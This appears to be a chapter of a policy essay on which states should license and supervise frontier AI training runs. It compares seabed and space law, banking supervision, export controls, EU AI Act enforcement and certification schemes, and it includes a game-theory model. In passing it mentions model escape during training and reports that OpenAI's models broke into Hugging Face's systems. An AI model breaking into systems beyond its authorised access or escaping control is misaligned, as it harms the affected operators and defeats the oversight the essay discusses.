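Under seabed law, too, responsibility depends on control as well as registration, at least on paper. If another state or its nationals "effectively control" a contractor, that state must sponsor it alongside the state of nationality. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2011 that joint sponsors are jointly and severally liable unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise. It noted one existing exception, which requires the controlling state to certify that the contractor is financially viable and makes that state liable if it fails in that duty.

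The Convention never defines effective control. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Briefing paper on Effective Control* (2024), some of the Convention's negotiators had concerns about the term and compromised by leaving the details to the Authority's future rules. Those rules still do not clearly define the term.

"Effective control" in seabed law can be read in two ways. On the regulatory reading, it depends on which state has the legal power to regulate the company, and the main evidence is where the company is registered. On the economic reading, it depends on who actually runs the company, judged by its parent companies, majority shareholders, voting rights, sources of money and who has the power to choose the board. Robb, Lily and Pecoraro (2024) report in *Effective control and state sponsorship in deep seabed mining* that the International Seabed Authority has so far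 accepted registration in the sponsoring state as sufficient.

The choice between the regulatory and economic readings matters for Nauru Ocean Resources, which is registered in Nauru but belongs to The Metals Company of Canada. Only Nauru needs to sponsor it under the regulatory reading, but Canada would probably have to as well under the economic one. The choice could also affect whether the company qualifies for the area it applied for, a part of the seabed reserved for the Authority itself and for developing countries. Annex III of the Convention requires a company applying for such an area to be under the effective control of its sponsor or of another qualified developing state.

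The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a campaign group, points out that this provision lists incorporation and effective control as separate conditions (DSCC, 2023). If registration were enough to prove control, the second condition would add nothing. This reading of the text is persuasive, but the regulatory reading has practical advantages. Anyone can check a company register, and the state of registration has direct legal power over the company. An economic test takes more investigation, and many small states lack corporate lawyers who specialise in such questions.

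Robb and colleagues conclude that the definition must include both a regulatory and an economic link. The sponsoring state may be unable to enforce its orders without a regulatory link, and someone else may be making the company's decisions if there is no economic link.

Another possible test comes from the International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, which decide which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. The state of incorporation has that right unless foreigners control the company, it has no substantial business there, and its management and financial control are both in one other state. Under this test, a shell company would belong to the state from which it is run, but a subsidiary with substantial local business would still belong to its state of incorporation, even if its parent made every important decision.

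The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control* (2025) gives a simpler definition, proposed by a working group at the Authority. Under this definition, a foreign state or national has effective control if it has the power to make the contractor's affairs follow its instructions. The question was still open in July 2026, and the Authority's *Updated draft indicative list of outstanding issues* (2026) lists it first among the key unresolved issues.

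That month the Netherlands and Canada, which lead the discussions, presented a draft standard using what they called a "factual approach". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), governments supported the idea but raised difficult cases. One asked what should happen if a foreign parent company overruled the instructions of the state of nationality. Others asked about contractors that had two possible controllers or changed owners during the contract. The meeting ended without agreement on a text.

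An AI treaty could adopt the power-to-instruct test more easily than the seabed negotiators can, because it would have no existing contracts to disturb. The test also suits developers whose shareholdings don't reliably show who is in charge. Anthropic, for example, set up a trust that has no financial stake in the company but can elect a majority of its board. For a training run, officials would ask who can order the run to start, change or stop. A cloud company can switch off the chips, but it can't tell the developer's engineers what to train, so it would not count as the controller.

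### One training run under ten rules

Suppose Halyard has grown. The parent company, Halyard Inc., is incorporated in the United States and directs all research from California. Its subsidiary Halyard Ireland signs a contract for computing power with a Singaporean cloud company that owns two data centres, one in Abu Dhabi and one in Johor, Malaysia.

Halyard runs the main phase of training in Abu Dhabi, using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reinforcement learning in Johor, using another 6 × 10²⁵. It keeps copies of the weights in Johor and California and sells access to customers in the European Union. All the countries involved have joined a treaty that requires a licence for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows which state would be responsible under various rules.

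| Rule | States it picks | Gap or overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation of the company that signs for the compute | Ireland | Ireland may find only lawyers and accountants to question |
| Economic control of the developer | United States | Its inspectors need consent to enter the data centres |
| Seabed sponsorship, with control read as registration | Ireland | The United States has no duty, though the parent makes the decisions |
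| Seabed sponsorship, with control read economically | Ireland and the United States | Two sponsors share liability; the host countries have no duty |
| Space law's "appropriate" state | United States, Ireland, UAE and Malaysia | Any of them could wait for another to act |
| Space law's launching state, adapted to training | The same four, and perhaps Singapore | Settles who pays for damage, not who issues a licence |
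| Site of the compute | UAE and Malaysia | Each sees only part of the run |
| Ownership of the chips | Singapore | The owner may not know what its customer is training |
| Location of the weights | United States and Malaysia | The answer changes whenever Halyard makes or moves a copy |
| Location of the users | EU member states | Too late to prevent theft or escape during training |

The launching-state row matches each role in a launch to its nearest equivalent in training. It includes the United States because a US company carries out the run, Ireland because an Irish company procures the compute, and the UAE and Malaysia because the run takes place on their territory. Singapore's inclusion is less certain because the space treaties refer to a state's own facility. A private owner's home state would count only if the treaty attributed the owner's activity to that state.

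The site rule has a loophole that Halyard might use unintentionally. The work at each site, Abu Dhabi and Johor, is below the threshold, but together they come to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50% more than the treaty allows without a licence. Neither host would require a licence unless it knew about the other site. The treaty would need to apply the threshold to the whole run, and somebody would need records from both data centres to calculate the total.

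Another weakness is that Halyard could influence which governments supervised it by choosing which of its companies applied for the licence. If Halyard Ireland applied, seabed law on the economic reading would require two sponsors. If the parent applied, the United States would be the only sponsor, because it would be the state of both nationality and control. The treaty should therefore define the applicant as the company that directs the training, whichever subsidiary signs the contracts.

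### Export rules and representatives

Governments already claim some authority over AI work in other countries, mainly through export controls and access to their markets. The United States can attach conditions when it licenses the sale of American chips. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. American officials can use these requirements to learn about data centres they have no right to enter.

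These powers become much weaker once a customer connects over the internet. The Commerce Department has generally not treated the remote use of a computer as an export of its chips. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer from China or certain other countries would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department control remote access more generally. Such rules are designed to keep computing power from rivals, so they would do little about Halyard, an American developer renting abroad, even if its model was unsafe.

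China has begun to control the models as well. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* explains that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

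Under the Chinese draft, a developer that installed a restricted model on a rented server in Johor would need permission, while one that served the same Malaysian customers from Shanghai would not. This distinction makes sense for a government worried about losing its technology, but it is a poor guide to safety because a customer can misuse a model without holding the weights. Still, a state that already licenses the movement of weights has a procedure it could adapt for an AI treaty.

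The European Union regulates foreign developers through access to its market. A developer based outside the EU must appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The representative must check that the developer has prepared the technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market, and answer requests from the European Commission's AI Office. If the representative has reason to believe the developer is breaking its obligations under the AI Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the office why.

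Halyard could appoint its Irish subsidiary as its representative. This would give officials a company within their jurisdiction that holds the documents and has a legal duty to answer their questions. Ireland would not become the licensing state, since the Commission supervises these models itself, and the representative would have no power to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi. An AI treaty could easily copy this arrangement by requiring each developer to name a responsible company in every country where it trains or stores a frontier model.

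### Data centres in orbit

Space law would apply directly to data centres in orbit, where some companies want to put them because solar power is plentiful. In May 2025 a Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, on which it later trained a tiny language model. Google plans two test satellites for early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

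Such plans are a long way from training frontier models in orbit. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 200 megawatts, roughly a thousand times the output of the International Space Station's solar arrays. A developer would also have to split the work among many satellites and connect them with very fast links.

If companies overcame these obstacles, Article VI would require a state to authorize and supervise the satellites. Each satellite would also have a state of registry with jurisdiction and control over it, a clearer rule than any that applies to Halyard's data centres on the ground. It is less obvious whether Article VI would cover the training. A broadcaster that rents capacity on a satellite does not normally need its own space licence, and a developer renting computing time could argue that it does not need one either.

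Even if Article VI did cover the developer, the state would only have to ensure that the developer complied with the Outer Space Treaty, which has no rules on dangerous models. Officials licensing the satellite might examine its radio frequencies and collision risk, but they would have no reason to ask what its chips were computing. Treaty drafters could deal with this by requiring the same AI licence for a training run wherever the chips are. A separate regime for orbit would give developers one more way to avoid stricter rules by moving their training.

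### A lead state, shared duties or the state with the compute

A version of Halyard's problem has already occurred in international banking. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had a holding company in Luxembourg and its main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and for years its managers worked in London. No regulator supervised the whole group. Authorities closed the bank in July 1991 after discovering massive fraud.

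The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from leading economies, responded in 1992 with minimum standards. Under these standards, every international bank should have a home authority that can supervise the entire group and has the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. A host country that considered the home supervision inadequate could restrict the bank or keep it out. In 1995 the European Union also began requiring banks to keep their head office in the country where they were registered.

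A similar rule for AI would make one lead state responsible for the whole developer. The best candidate is the state with effective control of the developer, because it has access to the people who decide what to train and the records that show what the model can do. For Halyard, that is the United States. Its regulator could add up the compute used in Abu Dhabi and Johor, test the model and issue a single licence. If control were divided, the states concerned would have to agree on a lead before training began and record their choice in a public register, as launching states decide which of them registers a satellite.

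This arrangement is weak because the other states depend on the lead regulator. Under European data protection law, the lead regulator is the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. In 2023 the Irish regulator did not propose a fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States. The other national authorities, acting through a joint board, made it impose one, which came to €1.2 billion. They could do this only because EU law gave them a binding vote. Few governments would accept such a vote over their own AI developers, so an AI treaty would probably have to protect other states in another way.

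Cumulative duties would make every linked state responsible for the part it could control. No state could then use the excuse that another government was in charge, and other regulators might make up for one regulator's failure. Rocket Lab's two licences suggest that two governments can manage this when they trust each other's checks. It would be harder with five, because Halyard might receive conflicting security instructions and each regulator might assume that another had tested the model. Some conflicts are simple to resolve. For example, if one state orders a halt and another allows the run to continue, the halt should prevail until they settle the matter.

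Cumulative duties can also spread too widely. UiT counts eight categories of actors whose conduct a state must control under Article 139 of the Law of the Sea Convention, including foreign companies that its own nationals control. It lists companies, ships and universities from 18 states as connected with American seabed applications. Some writers have asked whether the duty might extend to insurers and ports. A comparable list for a frontier model could include chip designers, data suppliers and electricity companies. An AI treaty should require states to control only the actors that can observe or stop a training run.

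Giving the main duty to the state that hosts the compute has practical advantages. The UAE can inspect the building in Abu Dhabi without asking anyone, and it can turn off the power. Other governments can check by satellite that the building exists. But inspectors would find chips, cables and electricity meters there, while the test results are in California. The UAE might also have very few people who could evaluate a frontier model, and its authority over the model would end when Halyard copied the weights to another country.

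The best arrangement would combine a lead state with narrow duties for the host states. The United States would license Halyard's whole run. The UAE and Malaysia would forbid their data centres to begin work on it without that licence. They would also send records to the American regulator, admit its inspectors on agreed terms and carry out any order to halt. Singapore would require the cloud company to identify its customers. Ireland would only need to stop the Irish subsidiary from buying compute for an unlicensed run. Each host could also refuse or stop the work on its own territory if it distrusted the American review.

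This gives the lead state a lot of influence, and most leading developers are in the United States or China. Countries without large data centres would have no training runs to license or stop. They could still refuse the finished product, but they would depend on others to prevent an accident during training.

The arrangement would be harder to apply if the United States stayed outside the treaty, as it has with the Law of the Sea Convention. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that, in American seabed licensing, leaving the common system concentrates responsibility on the state that issues the licence rather than removing it. The argument relies on duties to prevent pollution that customary international law imposes on all states, including those outside the Convention. Customary law also contains a general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, but no court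 has applied it to a frontier model.

The host's duty would therefore need a fallback for runs with no treaty state in the lead. The UAE and Malaysia would then have to combine their records and either license the run themselves or refuse it. A government without its own evaluators could borrow them from another treaty member, but it would also have to be willing to turn away an American developer that was paying for much of its data centre.

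## Would states supervise strictly or compete to be lenient?

A lead state can supervise a developer properly only if it is willing to slow the company down when necessary. At present the United States would be the lead state for most frontier developers, and China for almost all the others. A treaty would therefore depend heavily on how these two governments weigh safety against the advantages of the most capable models.

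### Nine companies in two countries

Epoch AI also scores models on a combined benchmark index. Its May 2026 data include leading models from five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek). A strict definition of the frontier might leave out the Chinese companies, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152. The United States and China also account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026.

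Seabed mining involves more companies than frontier AI does, and far more governments. A little over twenty contractors hold exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority, and close to twenty states sponsor them. In space, roughly two dozen companies and agencies from about ten countries put something into orbit in a typical year. But America's SpaceX, which now also owns xAI, made about half of all orbital launches in 2025, so launching is almost as concentrated as AI.

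Regulators can watch nine companies more easily than ninety because they can get to know each one's sites, senior staff and plans. A new competitor would have to buy a great many chips before it could join these companies. A treaty would also need few members to be useful, because two governments could cover nearly all frontier training.

The same concentration can make a government dependent on the companies it supervises. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's owner Elon Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, the only American spacecraft then making regular crew flights to the International Space Station. He backed down within hours, but NASA had no ready replacement. A month later the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A regulator that suspended one of their models could interrupt another department's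 work.

Officials also tend to know less than the companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which may help. But its unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

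### How long does control of a few companies help?

Even perfect supervision of the leading companies would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because other developers catch up and some publish their models' weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. The gap is 8 points on that index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

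In hacking, open-weight models take a little longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, and Britain's AI safety institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, can already do real damage. In a test by Epoch AI, it took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

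A delay of a few months can still be valuable. If a licensing state holds back a model that is very good at finding software flaws, companies can use the time to fix their systems. But the state would have to plan for what happens when the delay ends, a problem that space and seabed regulators don't have.

Thresholds based on compute make this harder. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and far below California's threshold. Yet it scored slightly higher than Grok 4, a model from six months earlier that probably took more than 80 times as much compute to train. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but Kimi K2.5 would still be much more efficient even if that estimate were far off. To cover such models, a treaty would need a test of capability as well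 as a compute threshold.

Only a few companies publish the strongest open models, and most of them are Chinese. China could require them to get a licence before releasing weights, but it would give up some commercial influence, since free models win users abroad for Chinese companies that might otherwise struggle against American ones.

### Why a leading power might prefer light rules

The usual fear in seabed law is that a mining company could seek sponsorship from a small state that wants its fees and lacks the staff to supervise it. The 2011 advisory opinion warned about such "sponsoring States of convenience". But the United States has since moved to license seabed mining outside the Authority, which shows that a large state can also offer companies a way around the common rules.

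A small country would struggle to attract a frontier developer with light rules alone. The developer also needs a huge supply of electricity, chips that may require an American export licence, and several thousand specialists willing to live there. The Gulf states can offer electricity and money, but they depend on American chips.

Countries that already have the companies face the stronger pressure to be lenient. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States should not accept binding limits. They think leading in AI gives the country security, growth and influence, and that China would use any American restraint to catch up or overtake it. They also expect authoritarian governments to sign a safety agreement and then ignore it. They add that nuclear inspectors could count scarce materials and bulky equipment, whereas AI inspectors would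 need deep access to models and code, which rival states are unlikely to give.

McBride and Thierer's point about access is serious, though they wrote before much of the recent work on verification, which may let inspectors check a training run without seeing the code. Their argument about costs is less convincing. They treat strict rules almost entirely as a concession to foreigners, but an American developer's accident could harm Americans first. A government would have reason to prevent that even if no other country did the same. It would probably still supervise less than would be best for the world, because some of the damage would fall on other countries.

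### A two-state game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can illustrate this problem. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to supervise their developers strictly or leniently. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better overall result for that state, as it weighs safety, profit and strategic advantage.

| A's choice | B's choice | Result for A and B | Result if a strict state restricts trade with a lenient one |
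|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Lenient | Strict | 8 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Strict | Lenient | 2 and 8 | 2 and 4 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Without trade restrictions, A does better by being lenient whatever B does. If B is strict, A gets 8 by being lenient and 6 by being strict. If B is lenient, A gets 3 by being lenient and 2 by being strict. The same holds for B, so both states choose leniency and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both were strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be strict does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

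Now suppose that a strict state restricts trade with a lenient one, which lowers the lenient state's payoff by 4. A state that is lenient alone now gets 8 − 4 = 4, less than the 6 it would get by being strict, so neither state wants to leave an agreement that both are keeping. But mutual leniency is also stable, because neither state then restricts trade, and a state that became strict alone would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 2.

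The outcome depends on what the states expect of each other. If A expects B to be strict with probability p, strictness is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) to A, and leniency is worth 4p + 3(1 − p). Strictness is better when p is above one third. If a state that is strict alone also loses 1, for instance through lost chip sales, p has to be above one half. A government that distrusts its rival may then choose leniency even though it would prefer an agreement.

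A state might also be lenient in secret. If the strict state detects leniency with probability q, the expected penalty is 4q, which exceeds the 2 points gained by cheating only when q is above one half. Verification would therefore need to be reasonably good, but would not have to be perfect.

A large third market, most obviously the European Union, could change the game further. If it reduced any lenient state's payoff by more than 2, A and B would each do better by being strict, whatever the other did, and mutual leniency would no longer be stable.

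Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so a state tempted to cheat has to consider how its partner will behave next year. But a government that expected a decisive advantage from reaching some capability first might value being the only lenient state at 20 rather than 8, and a trade penalty of 4 would not deter it.

### Certifying states rather than companies

The trade restrictions in the game resemble a proposal by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They would create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions. It would not approve individual companies or models, which would remain the job of national regulators. The scheme would work in five steps:

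1. Governments agree on minimum standards, and each state puts them into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models above a compute threshold, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. The organization audits each state. It examines the laws and also whether the regulator can reliably enforce them.
3. Certified states refuse to import AI products, or goods made with AI, if any part of the AI supply chain runs through an uncertified state.
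4. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other important inputs to uncertified states.
5. A state has to apply these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

Punishing a country that breaks a treaty usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave the job to others. The last step addresses this by applying the restrictions automatically, so a government has to make an effort to avoid imposing them.

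Civil aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground airlines, but the American aviation regulator can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of international standards. In May 2021 the American regulator downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. China and the EU have related rules.

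The Financial Action Task Force does something similar for money laundering. It judges whether a country's system achieves eleven practical outcomes, and puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists. Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. It is sensible to check results as well as laws, because local officials may protect a valued industry from national rules. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions until inspectors came from Beijing. Officials in a province or an American state with a prized AI company might be tempted to shield it in a similar way.

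Certification has an advantage over international inspection of companies because foreign officials would not need to see a developer's code or weights. The home regulator would see them, and the organization would check the regulator. States without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues suggest keeping the leading powers involved by reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for states advanced in nuclear technology.

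### Could certification restrain the United States or China?

Certification works best when large markets put pressure on smaller countries, but the important cases in AI are the United States and China. Money-laundering oversight gives little reason to expect such pressure to work on them. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on either of its lists of countries with weak controls. Congress passed a law on ownership reporting that took effect in 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from its reporting rules in March 2025.

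Aviation offers a better precedent. The American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. After a second crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft, the EU followed a day later, and the United States a day after that. Foreign regulators could not make Boeing redesign the aircraft, but they could close their airspace to it, and the EU carried out its own review before letting it fly again. Other states might likewise block or review an American AI model if they distrusted the American licence.

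The comparison is weaker for enforcement at the border. An aircraft has to land somewhere, but a model can answer questions over the internet, and customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is hard to control. It would be more practical for certified states to forbid only the sale of access to uncertified frontier models and leave ordinary goods alone. That would deprive a developer of most of its revenue in those states, but it would do little about open weights, which anyone can copy and earn their developer nothing directly.

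Import bans could also lead to disputes under trade law, which has exceptions for protecting life and for national security. Governments disagree about how far those exceptions extend.

Chips are easier to control than software, but the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China for strategic reasons. A penalty works only if good behaviour would end it. In the game, the lenient state avoids a penalty of 4 by becoming strict. China would gain nothing by supervising its developers strictly if the restrictions stayed in place. Trager and colleagues concede that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. The United States would have to offer China something in return for compliance, and more chips would be the most valuable offer but probably the hardest to get through Congress. China's progress in making its own chips also makes that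 offer less valuable.

Trager and colleagues warn that if a major market left the agreement, others might drop the compulsory restrictions, and the agreement might not survive. They would accept starting with a small group of states. A group without the United States or China would supervise hardly any frontier developers, but its combined market might still give American companies a reason to press for American membership.

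The proposal deliberately leaves out military AI. This makes agreement easier, but a government could move a sensitive project from a company to its armed forces, and the auditors would lose the right to ask about it.

Some evidence supports trade penalties. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects. Those with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to succeed. But treaties with trade provisions may also deal with easier problems, so we can't conclude from this finding that import restrictions would work for AI.

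### The United States and its own states

American policy since 2025 partly fits the prediction that a leading power will avoid slowing its companies. The federal government has repeatedly tried to stop U.S. states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify "burdensome" ones, and made some federal broadband money depend on states avoiding such laws, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

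According to the law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. Manatt expected the task force to use free-speech arguments against laws such as California's SB 53.

Overriding state laws does not always weaken the rules. The Obernolte and Trahan draft of June 2026 would have paired its three-year override with a duty on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Companies would have had one federal rule instead of several state ones, and whether that was stricter would have depended on how firmly the federal government enforced it.

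California is harder to reconcile with a race to be lenient. It has more frontier developers than any other state and therefore more to lose, but it was the first to pass a law for them. On 15 November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI, which is based in the state. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

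Two things may explain California's strictness. Its developers would find it difficult to leave, because so many of their staff and investors are there. And California isn't responsible for national defence, so it can leave competition with China to Washington. But its strictness has limits. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take safety measures and be able to shut their models down. SB 53, the law that followed, was milder.

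Congress did little before the midterm elections. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a fairly weak measure on electricity costs as the most that Congress could plausibly pass before the vote. The new Congress is more interested in regulation, but the president can veto its bills. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the prospect of a light compromise in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Supporters of stricter rules could point out that voters' concern about jobs, children and accidents can make leniency politically riskier at home, which the two-state game leaves out.

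### Europe delays some rules and enforces others

The EU has relaxed part of its AI Act, partly to improve competitiveness. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, member governments gave final approval in June 2026 to delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Rules for stand-alone systems will apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and rules for AI built into products from August 2028. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

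However, the delay did not cover frontier developers' duties, and National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the change for a broad pause. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

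These decisions suggest that governments find it easier to be strict with other countries' companies. The thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers that use high-risk AI got more time, while frontier developers, most of which are American or Chinese, did not. Similarly, in November 2023, when the French start-up Mistral looked like a possible European champion, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for large general-purpose models with voluntary codes. They failed, although the final law put the heaviest duties only on the largest models.

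This is mildly encouraging for a treaty, because governments without a leading developer have less reason to be lenient, and some of them have large markets. They are the natural members of a certification scheme, provided they are prepared for American retaliation, which the EU would have to expect if it blocked an important American model.

### Do developers leave?

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and it stayed.

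Companies have gone further in withholding products. McBride and Thierer note that several have refused to release AI models to European consumers. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models in the EU because of what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment there. Its complaint was mainly about rules on using personal data for training. Withholding a product can put pressure on a government, but the company loses sales and remains subject to the rules of the country where it trains its models.

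There is no evidence that developers have relocated to get lighter rules. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move" to places with lighter rules, and that avoiding such rules could become a competitive advantage. It gives no example of a developer that has done so. The Chinese companies that trained models in South-East Asia were looking for chips they could not buy at home. A company may have chosen a site partly for its light rules without saying so, and outsiders would have trouble separating that motive from the appeal of cheap power or tax breaks.

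Safety rules for frontier developers are also very new, and so far they cost little compared with a training run. A developer has no reason to move thousands of people to avoid writing a risk plan or reporting an incident, but it would have much more reason to move if licensing could stop a run for three months. The lack of relocation under today's rules is therefore weak evidence about how companies would respond to a treaty.

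### How strict rules spread

Large markets can also push standards up. After the EU adopted its data protection law in 2016, companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft applied much of it worldwide. Trager and colleagues cite research that found it influenced company policies or laws in at least 120 countries. Political scientists call this the Brussels effect, which occurs when following the strictest rule everywhere is cheaper than making a different product for each market.

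Rules about training should spread this way more easily than rules about features. A developer can switch off a feature for European users, as Meta's decision to withhold its models suggests, but it would be unlikely to train a second frontier model just for Europe. If the EU required a particular test during training or a security standard for the weights, the developer would probably comply for every customer. Marwala wants to build on this by making market access depend on auditable records of how developers trained and tested each model, which other countries would then recognise.

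The EU's influence over foreign developers depends on their wanting to sell there. It can't use access to its market as leverage over a model that an American company keeps for its own researchers, and internal use is becoming more valuable as AI speeds up the companies' research. A developer that expected a large advantage from a few months of private use might delay European sales for that long. Only its home government could then supervise it, and that government might want the same advantage.

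## Could one due diligence standard bind every state equally?

If only a developer's home government can supervise a model, other countries need a standard for judging whether that government is doing its job. Seabed law has one, which comes from the unanimous 2011 advisory opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea who handle mining cases.

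### Best efforts, on paper and in practice

In paragraph 110, the Chamber required a sponsoring state "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" to make its contractor comply. The duty concerns effort rather than results, but passing a good law is not enough. The state must also show "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules and monitoring companies, under a test the Chamber adopted in paragraph 115 from a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay.

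Suppose two countries have identical AI licensing laws, and in each a thief copies a model's weights. In the first, inspectors had tested the developer's security every few months, and the thief used a flaw that nobody knew about. In the second, inspectors had twice reported the flaw the thief used, but the regulator let training continue. Although the damage may be the same, only the second country has failed in its duty, and a court would find the evidence mainly in the regulator's records rather than in the law.

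The table turns each part of the standard into a duty for a state that hosts a frontier developer.

| Paragraphs | Duty of a state that sponsors a seabed contractor | Counterpart for a frontier developer's state |
|---|---|---|
| 110–116 | Make best possible efforts to secure compliance | Inspect developers, test their safeguards and act on the findings |
| 117 | Be stricter with riskier activities and keep up with new knowledge | Tighten licence conditions as models become more capable |
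| 131 | Act on plausible signs of risk without waiting for proof | Require safeguards once tests suggest a dangerous capability |
| 141–150 | Ensure that the contractor assesses environmental impact first | Require a risk assessment before large training runs and internal use |
| 158–162 | Meet the same standard as other sponsors, with some allowance for capabilities | Meet the same standard, with outside evaluators if necessary |
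| 219–222 | Keep laws in force during the contract and after exploration ends, and review them | Keep security rules in force for as long as the developer holds the weights |
| 223–226 | Use laws and administrative measures, not only a contract | Legislate, and do not rely only on voluntary agreements |
| 239 | Make the contractor's obligations enforceable | Give the regulator power to halt work and impose penalties |
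| 240–241 | Apply environmental rules at least as strict as the Authority's | Apply safety rules at least as strict as an agreed minimum |

The Chamber let each state choose its own measures, as long as they were reasonable, not arbitrary and adopted in good faith. One country could therefore license training runs while another licensed companies and put strict conditions on each run.

### A standard that becomes stricter

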